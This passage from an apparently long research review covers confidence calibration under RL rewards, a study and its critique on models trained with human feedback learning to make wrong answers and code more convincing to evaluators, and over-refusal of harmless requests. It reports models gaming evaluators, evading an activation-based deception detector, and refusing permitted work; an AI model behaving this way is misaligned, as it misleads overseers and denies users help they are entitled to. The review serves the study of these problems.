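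| Standard PPO | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| PPO with confidence requests, ordinary reward model | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| PPO-M | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| PPO-C | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

Leng and colleagues write that standard PPO degrades calibration, but their results are mixed. It raised expected calibration error (ECE) in only 11 of the 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompting style. ECE rose in 15 of the 24 when the training prompts included requests for a confidence score, so that the ordinary reward model was scoring those numbers. This second result fits their explanation better, because a reward model's bias towards high confidence scores can do the most harm when the model states such scores during training.

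PPO-M had a lower ECE than standard PPO in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and PPO-C did in all 24. On GSM8K, PPO-M also raised accuracy from 73.9% to 77.0%, and scores on two benchmarks of open-ended conversation changed little. But a lower ECE did not always mean that stated confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. When Llama3-8B answered CommonsenseQA without written reasoning, PPO-C cut its ECE from 0.17 to 0.05 by lowering its stated confidence overall, but its AUROC, which measures that separation, stayed at 0.58.

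The same loss can be added to DPO. On CommonsenseQA without written reasoning, adding it reduced Mistral-7B's ECE from 0.18 to 0.05. Ordinary DPO on the same additional data reached 0.12, so about half of the gain came from the data.

PPO-M did less well in an independent test. *From Sampling to Cognition*, by Li, He and colleagues, reports ECE averaged over TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA. For Llama-3-8B, ECE was 0.265 with a simple prompt for a confidence score, 0.309 after PPO and 0.268 after PPO-M, so PPO-M only brought it back to about its starting level. For Mistral-7B, ordinary PPO improved calibration, lowering ECE from 0.273 to 0.182, and PPO-M did no better (0.187). A method that scores stated confidence against the correct answer did better on both models, with an ECE of 0.098 for Llama and 0.153 for Mistral.

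### Why guessing pays under a correctness reward

Correctness rewards can produce false confidence even though they do not favour confident wording. In the usual scheme, a correct answer scores 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", scores 0. If an answer has probability p of being correct, giving it scores p on average, while abstaining scores 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining however small the chance of being right, such as 1 in 365 for a birthday picked at random.

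Kalai and colleagues make this argument mainly about benchmarks. They imagine two similar models, one that admits uncertainty whenever it should and one that always guesses when unsure. The model that guesses scores higher on nearly every leading benchmark, so developers who compete on those benchmarks will prefer it. In RLVR the effect is more direct, because the same scoring rule is the training reward.

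Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR, shows how training can wear away abstention. For each question the model writes a group of responses, and the algorithm adjusts each response's probability according to

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a question it can't answer, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Four responses say "I don't know", three guess wrongly and one guesses correctly by luck. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65. The other seven responses each get −0.38, so training discourages saying "I don't know" as strongly as guessing wrongly. If no guess had been correct, all eight rewards would have been equal and the model would have learned nothing from the question. This reward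 therefore never reinforces abstention, and it discourages abstention whenever a guess in the same group is correct.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is a penalty for errors. heise online's *How OpenAI explains why LLMs appear confident when they have no idea* describes it as a confidence target, meaning that the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a given threshold. If t is the threshold, a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and an error costs t/(1−t). The expected score for answering is then

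p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. On ten questions at 60%, it would expect six correct answers and four errors, for a total of −6, where the usual scheme would have given it +6. Abstaining on all ten would score 0.

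Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, calls the aim behavioural calibration. The model doesn't have to state a probability, but its choice to answer or abstain has to reflect one. The scheme's weak point is that a model which wrongly estimates its chance of being right at 95% will still answer and be penalised for its errors. Kalai and colleagues also want the penalty in the main benchmarks, because they expect separate hallucination tests to have little influence while the main ones still reward guessing.

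### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Instead of rewarding abstention, developers can have the model always answer and reward it for an accurate confidence figure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier term to the correctness reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and q is the stated confidence. The method is called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p². For example, when p is 0.6, stating a confidence of 0.6 gives an expected reward of 0.36, while stating full certainty gives 0.20. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

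That second property depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score also rewards honest confidence, but it can give a deliberate error a higher reward than an honest attempt. Under a correctness reward plus a logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, and Damani and colleagues prove that it does not create this incentive. The danger may be small in practice. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the method that scored confidence against correct answers used a logarithmic rule, and its accuracy was within about a point of the prompted models'.

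Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The model saw eight paragraphs with each question. These included both necessary paragraphs for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | ECE, six other datasets |
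|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLVR lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37 by making the model more accurate. The model still seems to have claimed near-certainty, even on questions whose evidence was missing. Its ECE exactly equalled its error rate and its AUROC was 0.50, the same figures that a model claiming 100% confidence in every answer would produce. ECE also matched the error rate, at 0.46, on the other datasets, where RLVR did not make the model much more accurate.

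With RLCR, stated confidence matched accuracy almost perfectly on HotpotQA, and accuracy fell by less than a point. The improvement carried over only partly to the other datasets, where the ECE of 0.21 is still large. A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were correct, was nearly as well calibrated on HotpotQA (ECE 0.07) and slightly worse than RLCR elsewhere (0.24). RLCR also gives the model an incentive to answer every question, since the expected reward, p², is never negative. The model is rewarded for giving a weak answer with low stated confidence, so users have to notice the confidence score to know that the answer may be wrong.

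Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward makes training harder. If a model tends to be more confident when it is right, an update that favours correct answers also raises its confidence. If the model is already overconfident, better calibration requires lower confidence, so the two updates move confidence in opposite directions. This is compatible with the proof by Damani and colleagues, which is about the best policy, because Ma and colleagues are concerned with the training steps towards it.

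DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation) has the model write its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. Training applies only the correctness reward to the tokens before the marker and only a confidence reward to the tokens after it. The target confidence is a weighted average of the answer's own correctness (1 or 0) and the accuracy of the whole group of answers to the question. If two of eight answers are correct and the weights are equal, the target is 0.625 for each correct answer and 0.125 for each incorrect one. Including the group's accuracy makes the target less noisy than using the single answer's correctness alone.

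Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and averaged the results over five benchmarks. When the models stated their confidence, GRPO reached 57.4% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.372, RLCR 56.5% with 0.139, and DCPO 60.8% with 0.128. Removing only the separation of updates from DCPO lowered its accuracy to 57.3% and raised its ECE to 0.258. RLCR's average accuracy was about one point below GRPO's, but the gap was larger on the 2024 AIME problems, where RLCR scored 32.8% and GRPO 40.0%.

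The claim that RLVR makes models more overconfident has weaker support. The test uses positive calibration error, which adds up the terms of expected calibration error (ECE) only for bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, in order to exclude improvements that come only from higher accuracy. After GRPO, this measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. Some of the reported values are also higher than the ECE for the same answers, which should be impossible because the measure includes only some of the ECE terms. The large differences between methods are probably real, but the small ones deserve little weight.

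The group also explains overconfidence theoretically, arguing that without a term that keeps probabilities spread out, the best policy under a correctness reward puts all its probability on a single correct response. However, any policy that gives probability only to correct responses is optimal, even if it divides that probability among several. The reward therefore doesn't require the collapse onto one response, so the cause would have to lie in how training proceeds.

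Li and colleagues question whether accuracy is the right target for a model's confidence. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times seems to hold a firm false belief, while one that gives ten different wrong answers has no settled answer, yet both have an accuracy of zero. Their method sets the target at 0.25 for the first model and near 0 for the second. These targets describe the model's state more fully, but a user would rather see 0% for both. Even so, their method had the lowest ECE of those they compared (0.075 for Llama-3-8B and 0.078 for Mistral-7B).

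### Longer reasoning and unanswerable questions

Damani and colleagues cite several studies in which reasoning models had worse calibration or more hallucinations than base models, especially after training with a reward for correctness alone. In one of these, AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) conclude that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions. But Damani and colleagues also cite evidence from Yoon and colleagues (2025) that reasoning can improve calibration by letting a model reflect on its own confidence. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the announcement of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, describes GPT-5 as having significantly fewer hallucinations, especially when it reasons.

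These findings are hard to compare because a reasoning model differs from its base model in both training and how much it writes. Leng and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by prompting the same trained models to answer with and without written reasoning. After standard PPO, reasoning lowered ECE for both models on GSM8K and on a counting task. On GSM8K, Llama3-8B's ECE fell from 0.88 to 0.26 as its accuracy rose from 11% to 74%. On the other four datasets, which mostly test knowledge, reasoning raised ECE for both models and slightly lowered their accuracy. Reasoning seems to have improved calibration on tasks where it helped the models find the answer, and slightly worsened it on tasks that mainly required knowing a fact.

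In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) claim that too much reasoning causes overconfidence. They propose that a model commits to a hypothesis early, then writes more and more text consistent with it, and so becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to say whether "All A are B" and "All B are C" imply that all C are A. It incorrectly answered "yes" with full confidence, both without reasoning and after a short explanation.

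Their data do not support the general claim. They prompted the model for four amounts of reasoning on 47 trick questions:

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Light | 73% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 65% | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Heavy | 74% | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Confidence exceeded accuracy by the most when the model did no reasoning and, narrowly, by the least when it reasoned the most. The reported values for expected calibration error (ECE) can't be right, because ECE is never smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, yet it is smaller in every row of the table. Only 42% of the responses contained a usable answer and confidence score, and Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that the discarded responses may have been less certain. They tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, only without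 reasoning. There were too few questions to establish whether the rise in overconfidence between light and medium reasoning is a real effect.

Early commitment does affect token probabilities. The trace usually contains the answer before the model writes its final answer, so the answer's tokens are easy to predict whether or not they are right. Damani and colleagues used those probabilities as the confidence measure for their RLVR model on HotpotQA. The probabilities ranked correct answers above incorrect ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of any method they tried on that dataset. But nearly all of the probabilities were too high, and the ECE was 0.36, barely better than for the model's stated confidence. Determining how early a model settles on its answer internally requires evidence from inside the network.

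Whether longer reasoning helps a model recognise an unanswerable question may therefore depend on what the reward encourages it to write. An RLCR model writes an analysis of its own uncertainty before it states a number, and a careless analysis lowers its reward. Damani and colleagues suggest that this analysis may explain why RLCR's calibration carried over to new datasets. They suggest it may also have helped that the confidence figures had to keep adapting as the model improved, and that the same network produced both the answers and the confidence figures. Under a plain correctness reward, a model that notices a missing paragraph gets no reward unless it then guesses the right answer.

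## Whether training for approval makes wrong answers more convincing

A misleading confidence figure does less harm when the reader can check the answer and catch the mistake. But rewarding a model for answers that people judge to be correct may also make its errors harder to notice, so that it gains more approval without being right more often.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. Its evaluators accept 40 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, so approval is 60%. If training changes only how the model argues for its wrong answers, and the evaluators then accept 33 of them, approval rises to 73% while accuracy stays at 50%. A developer who tracks approval would see progress. The problem shows up in the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept, which rises from 40% to 66%.

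Researchers can measure false confidence with only an answer key, but how convincing an error is depends on who reads it and how long they have. An error can also be convincing without any expression of certainty, as when a faulty computer program looks correct.

Researchers have built deceptive models on purpose, for example by fine-tuning a model to write flawed code whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, instead asked whether a model would learn to mislead people when nobody meant to teach it to. They call this behavior "U-Sophistry", where the U means unintended by the developers and doesn't imply that the model has intentions of its own.

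### The experiment

The team used two tasks. QuALITY is a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens, and the model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through a freelancing site were given the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. APPS is a set of programming problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

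For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO against two reward models. The task-specific one learned from people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the general one from votes on Chatbot Arena, where users compare replies from two models.

For APPS, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they gave the full reward to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. In a pilot, evaluators had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The test-based reward agreed with the evaluators' verdicts (correlation 0.59) almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another (0.63). Because this reward came from a weak automated check, the APPS result is evidence about poor verification at least as much as about learned preferences.

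| Task and reward | Change in approval | Change in true accuracy | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 points | Little change | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 points | −1.8 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | Little change | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The paper's summary lists false positives as rising by 24.1% and 18.3%. These figures are percentage points. In relative terms, the evaluators accepted about 60% more wrong answers than before. The team calculated the rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise.

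With the general reward, almost all the extra approvals went to wrong answers. The changes in approval, accuracy and evaluator error imply that, as a share of all answers, approved wrong answers rose by 9.3 percentage points and approved right answers by 0.1. On APPS, if accuracy stayed the same, practically all the extra approvals also went to wrong programs.

The rise in evaluators' errors doesn't seem to come from taking less care. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after the model was trained, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, though the APPS result, with ten evaluators, was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

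Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct, and had people judge a smaller sample. Accuracy rose, and false positives rose much less than under the flawed rewards. On QuALITY, evaluators often chose "unsure" because this reward did nothing to improve the explanations. The comparison suggests that the choice of reward matters, but it only compares a flawed judge with a perfect one and doesn't test a fallible judge who has read the passage.

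### What the convincing errors looked like

On QuALITY, the model invented evidence both before and after PPO, but the evidence was more convincing after. On a question about the effects of open-access publishing, the trained model defended the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained model also argued for the same answer throughout, whereas the earlier model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which made its errors easier to spot.

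Wrong programs got past evaluators without rhetoric, partly by passing the evaluators' own tests. In a problem about how long a set of winter tyres lasts, the earlier model's program failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's program passed all three of the evaluator's tests but only 44.7% of the full set. Wrong programs also became harder to read after training, with more tangled control flow and fewer helper functions. In one case, the earlier model's program was clear enough for an evaluator to see that it missed a condition. The trained model's program for the same problem was worse (it passed 32.6% of the full tests against 58.1%), but the evaluator couldn't follow it and fell back on writing tests, and it passed them all.

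The team then tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It had worked well on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on the team's own model it did barely better than guessing. One possible reason is that their model did not represent its programs as flawed, so there was nothing for the detector to find.

### What a review of the code found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) ran the published code for QuALITY with the general reward, originally intending to build on the experiment. They got a similar result in simulation, where reward rose and accuracy slipped. But their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of the questions. Even the fine-tuned model that Wen's team had released, which had not yet undergone PPO, chose B 88.5% of the time.

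The code turned out to cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the story.

A model in this position can't learn to be right on most questions, and a judge without the story can't reward it for being right, so the main thing left to learn is how to sound right. The accuracy figures fit this account. The original model scored about 52% before PPO and 50% after, and guessing between two answers gives 50%. Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper mentions neither choice. A table in its appendix does list the reward models' inputs without the story, but the paper doesn't comment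 on the omission.

They then corrected and reran this one setting. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and switched to Llama 3.1 8B because Llama 2 can't handle texts that long. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, and they rewrote the prompts, which now warned that a checker would flag any quotation not found in the story. This time reward and accuracy both rose, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. They concluded that the original finding did not hold up in the setting they had tested.

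Because several things had changed at once, Chandna and colleagues ran another version with the new model and prompts but the old restrictions on access to the story. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain. But reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls, did not return. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the missing information entirely explains the reward hacking, since the new model or prompts apparently removed it even with the information still missing. Their definition is also narrower than the original claim, because it excludes a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance, and such a model is still gaining approval without becoming more accurate.

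The rerun also did not repeat the human study. A model that is right 72% of the time may still give wrong answers that are more persuasive than its wrong answers were before training. The rerun undermines the evidence that preference training failed to improve accuracy on QuALITY. It also makes the size of the rise in false positives hard to trust, though it doesn't show that the rise would disappear.

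The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the experiment with these faults fixed, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the effect.

### The reply

Wen's team responded in the version of the critique posted on LessWrong, an online forum. They said they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate judges who don't have time to check a long text. They added that truncation is common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may well have the same problem. They also said they had not prompted the model to deceive or fine-tuned it on deceptive examples. They considered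 the line between intended and unintended behavior debatable, but stood by describing the model's behavior as unintended.

The evaluators in this study had the story in front of them, so the reward model represented a judge with less information than they had. The point about hurried judges partly defends this choice, since people do rate answers without reading the sources, but it doesn't justify withholding most of the story from the model that has to answer. The QuALITY experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title: a model that usually lacks the information to answer, trained against a judge that can't check its answers, learns to sound right. Some real training may look like this, but the setup doesn't represent RLHF in general well.

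Neither side disputes that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues call this clearly true and say it has already happened in production systems. But those systems had learned from their users' reactions, and the critics doubt that the experiment shows much about training on the judgements of hired annotators.

### Assertive wording hides errors from raters

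Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that people miss more errors in text that sounds confident. The researchers had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative, or to use simpler or more complex language. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves.

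| Style | Outputs in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Outputs in which the researchers marked one |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported a little over half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious text, and fewer than a tenth as many in assertive text. They rated the assertive outputs as more accurate, although those outputs were probably less accurate. The researchers' figures are rough, based on about 60 outputs per style, and the researchers were not neutral judges of their own hypothesis. Cautious outputs also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which helps explain why they contained fewer errors but not why crowdworkers reported more errors in them than in the assertive ones.

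When other crowdworkers gave each output a single quality score, factual errors lowered the score much less than refusals did. Assertiveness and quality scores were strongly correlated (0.68), although Hosking and colleagues point out that people may perceive good answers as more assertive. They offer only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score, but the two models differ in many other ways.

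So raters have a blind spot that a reward model could learn from, just as it can learn from their preference for longer answers, and some reward models already favour high stated confidence. But Hosking and colleagues didn't train any models, so their study can't show that a policy would learn to exploit the blind spot.

### What a decisive experiment would need

A better test would train three copies of the same model, one rewarded according to the judgements of people with limited time, one according to the judgements of people with time to check properly, and one for true correctness. The model and the judges would both see everything needed to answer. A further run could withhold the source from the judges alone, which would test the defence Wen's team gave without also preventing the model from learning the answer. Each run would need repeating because PPO results vary.

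New evaluators would then judge right and wrong answers from every version, without knowing which version wrote them. They need to see both kinds because evaluators who have become more willing to accept any answer will also accept more wrong ones. If false positives rose only for the copy trained on hurried judgements, that would be strong evidence for the claim. If they rose just as much for the copy trained on correctness, the cause would more likely be that training in general makes a model write better.

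Such a study would also need more questions than the original. Wen's team sampled 250 per task, and a model with 72% accuracy would get about 70 of those wrong. A fair comparison would use only the questions that the model had also got wrong before training, which would be fewer still.

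## Over-refusal: declining harmless requests

Hosking's crowdworkers gave much lower ratings to refusals of ordinary writing tasks. But when a request looked dangerous, raters in early safety training often preferred a reply that avoided it, and models trained on those preferences began to refuse harmless requests that looked dangerous.

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model over-refuses if it declines the typical test question "How do I destroy my inbox before Monday morning?" because of the word "destroy". The same reply would be correct if the user had asked for help with a real crime, so the wording of a reply doesn't show whether it is an over-refusal. An evasive answer leaves out what the user wanted without openly declining, perhaps by offering general thoughts on stress at work. A model that says it doesn't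 know someone's birthday is admitting that it lacks knowledge, not responding to a risk.

These categories are harder to separate when researchers score replies. The classifier for OR-Bench, a large over-refusal benchmark, sorts replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts both kinds of refusal as over-refusal. Replies about fictional characters are also hard to score. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) records a partial refusal if a model says it doesn't know Harry Potter's passport number, while *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) gives full credit to a reply explaining that a fictional character has no passport number.

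### When refusing pays

A model can't see what a user will do with its answer, so it has to act on a probability. Let p be the probability that the request is harmful, C the cost of wrongly complying and H the cost of wrongly refusing. If correct decisions cost nothing, then

expected cost of complying = p × C

expected cost of refusing = (1 − p) × H

Refusing is cheaper when p × C is greater than (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to

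p > H/(H + C)

If wrongly complying is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing (C = 9H), the model should refuse once the probability of harm exceeds 10%. Almost nine in ten requests just above that threshold are harmless, so any sensible policy under uncertainty will include some over-refusal. The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and 0.1% if C = 999H.

The probability p depends on how common harmful requests are as well as on what the request looks like. Suppose a model refuses whenever it sees a certain cue, which appears in 95% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration:

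| Share of all requests that are harmful | Harmful requests with the cue, per 100,000 | Harmless requests with the cue, per 100,000 | Chance that a request with the cue is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 1,500 | 97% |
| 1% | 950 | 2,970 | 24% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 2,997 | 3% |

At C = 9H, refusing on this cue is still the better choice when 1% of requests are harmful, even though three quarters of the refusals are mistaken. When 0.1% are harmful, complying is better. The top row resembles a safety-training set in which half the prompts are harmful. A model trained on such a set learns that the cue almost always indicates harm, and nothing in the data corrects this for everyday use.

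### How models learn to refuse too much

Human preference rewards produced a well-known early case of over-refusal. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic trained an assistant on crowdworkers' preferences for helpful and harmless replies. The group's next paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), reports that this assistant often refused to answer controversial questions and, after one objectionable request, could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The paper attributes this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs.

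This can happen even if nobody prefers evasion in general. When a request is harmful, an evasive reply is a safe choice, so comparisons on such requests consistently favor evasion. They teach the model about C and very little about H. Comparisons that reward helpfulness could teach it about H, but if their requests look nothing like the harmful ones, the model can tell the two sets apart by appearance.

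Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for the features that models use to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. One example is a request for help making a fake testimonial video. Most of its words are harmless, including "Can you help me" and "create a video". Training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model can learn to associate the harmless parts with refusing too. Xue and colleagues call these parts refusal triggers.

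To extract the triggers, they gave each harmful training request to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which listed the harmless events in the request and removed only the harmful content, changing the text as little as possible. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening a filing cabinet legally. The team then checked that GPT-4o would answer the new version, and repeated the extraction if it wouldn't. They also had GPT-4o reword each trigger at three increasing distances from the original. The loosest rewording of the filing-cabinet request is only about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

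They then fine-tuned a Llama 3 variant that rarely refused anything. It refused 4% of the triggers before this training and all of them after SFT on harmful requests and refusals alone. When benign examples carried 80% of the weight in training, it refused 71% of the triggers and 45% of the loosest rewordings.

The evidence from the model's activations is weaker. In a Llama 2 model trained to refuse, the team compared activations for ordinary user requests with activations for the triggers. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Refused requests were more similar to their nearest triggers than answered requests were. But the team took the activations at the last token, from layer 15 onward, where the model may already be preparing its reply. The model refused about 95% of the triggers, so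 refused requests may resemble triggers partly because the model is about to refuse both.

Tests of the proposed remedy give better evidence about the cause. Xue and colleagues used the 248 triggers as benign training examples, paired with helpful answers, and compared them with about 22,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. They trained on each set with SFT and with reinforcement learning, where a rule-based reward checked whether the response was harmful. The table shows refusal rates on everyday requests, school mathematics problems and OR-Bench-Hard, the harder part of OR-Bench. The last column shows the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

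| Training of the Llama 3 variant | Everyday requests refused | Mathematics refused | OR-Bench-Hard refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0% | 17% | 86% |
| SFT with Alpaca | 57% | 96% | 100% | 1% |
| SFT with triggers | 21% | 1% | 59% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning with Alpaca | 7% | 0% | 98% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning with triggers | 4% | 0% | 57% | 25% |

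The smaller set of benign examples reduced over-refusal far more, despite being a hundredth the size, because its examples resembled the harmful ones. When the team replaced the triggers with looser rewordings, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21% to 55–60%, about the same as with Alpaca.

The trigger explanation fits the 96% refusal rate on school mathematics less well, because those problems have little in common with requests for help with crimes. The model may instead have learned to recognise Alpaca's style and refuse everything else. Benign examples written like the harmful ones would also prevent this. But those examples didn't make refusals accurate, since the model still refused more than half of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by keywords such as "Sorry, I cannot", which miss evasive answers.

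### What the benchmarks measure and where current models stand

XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, covers ten types of safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as figures of speech and questions about fictional characters, and includes unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, is much larger, with 80,000 automatically generated prompts across ten categories that models commonly reject. It also includes truly toxic prompts, which help identify models that answer everything.

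Yuan, Nie and colleagues extended the XSTest approach in their Exaggerated Safety Benchmark (XSB), which has 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts of twelve types. Labels mark the words in each prompt that are likely to cause a refusal. People judged four models' replies by hand. The share of safe prompts fully or partly refused was 3.9% for DeepSeek-R1, 5.4% for Llama 3.3, 21.1% for DeepSeek-Coder and 27.4% for Qwen2-VL, a model for images and text. Sensitive words alone don't explain these refusals, because the rates also varied with the type of request. All four models answered every safe request for a definition, including one about the chemical composition of a nerve agent. Qwen2-VL refused 48% of questions about historical events, and DeepSeek-Coder fully or partly refused 80% of requests for fictional characters' private details.

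XSB also has a version with 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each, where every prompt is safe in its scenario but often not outside it. In one scenario, the user is preparing arguments for an ethics course. A model has to keep track of the scenario to identify the request as harmless. Refusals were far more common in this version, averaging around 70% for Qwen2-VL, while DeepSeek-R1 complied a little over 60% of the time.

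All these models date from 2025 or earlier. In August 2026, Jordan ran prompts from the public benchmarks through six commercial models and described the classic over-refusal suites as close to saturated, meaning that models rarely refused their prompts. Anthropic's Opus 5 still refused 6.2% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, and the provider's separate classifier blocked another 17.4% before the model could answer. Both look like refusals to a user, but training the model differently would change only the 6.2%.

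Refusals of everyday requests are uncommon. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The open-weight model Beam refused 2.3% of them, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Some of the prompts were probably harmful, so the over-refusal rates are lower. But according to the same report, Beam complied less often with harmless requests on sensitive subjects, which a low average can hide unless those requests are examined separately.

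Over-refusal also looks worse on freshly generated prompts than on the old suites. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models from the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98% to 99% for safety but complied with only 78% to 84% of benign borderline questions. Across all the models tested, those with higher safety scores tended to over-refuse more (rank correlation 0.836). XSTest scores had no significant relation to the new over-refusal scores, so a near-perfect XSTest result does little to predict how a model will handle new borderline questions.

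### Reasoning about a policy before answering

If refusals come from surface cues, a model that first thinks about what the user is asking might refuse less often by mistake. In 2024, OpenAI built a training method around this idea, called deliberative alignment, and used it for its reasoning models o1 and o3. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Developers add the written safety policy to a request and instruct a reasoning model to consult it, and the model produces a trace and an answer. A judge model that also has the policy removes examples with unsafe answers. SFT then uses the original request without the policy, so the model has to learn to recall and apply the rules itself. After that, reinforcement learning rewards the model for refusing or complying correctly.

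With this method, the model still makes a yes-or-no decision based mostly on the user's apparent intent. OpenAI's team gives an example in which o3 was asked two versions of a technical question about setting off fireworks. It fully answered the neutrally worded version and flatly refused the one that sounded more suspicious. Both versions asked for the same information, so at least one of those decisions had to be wrong.

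Safe completions, the team's alternative, reward the model according to what its answer contains:

reward = helpfulness × safety

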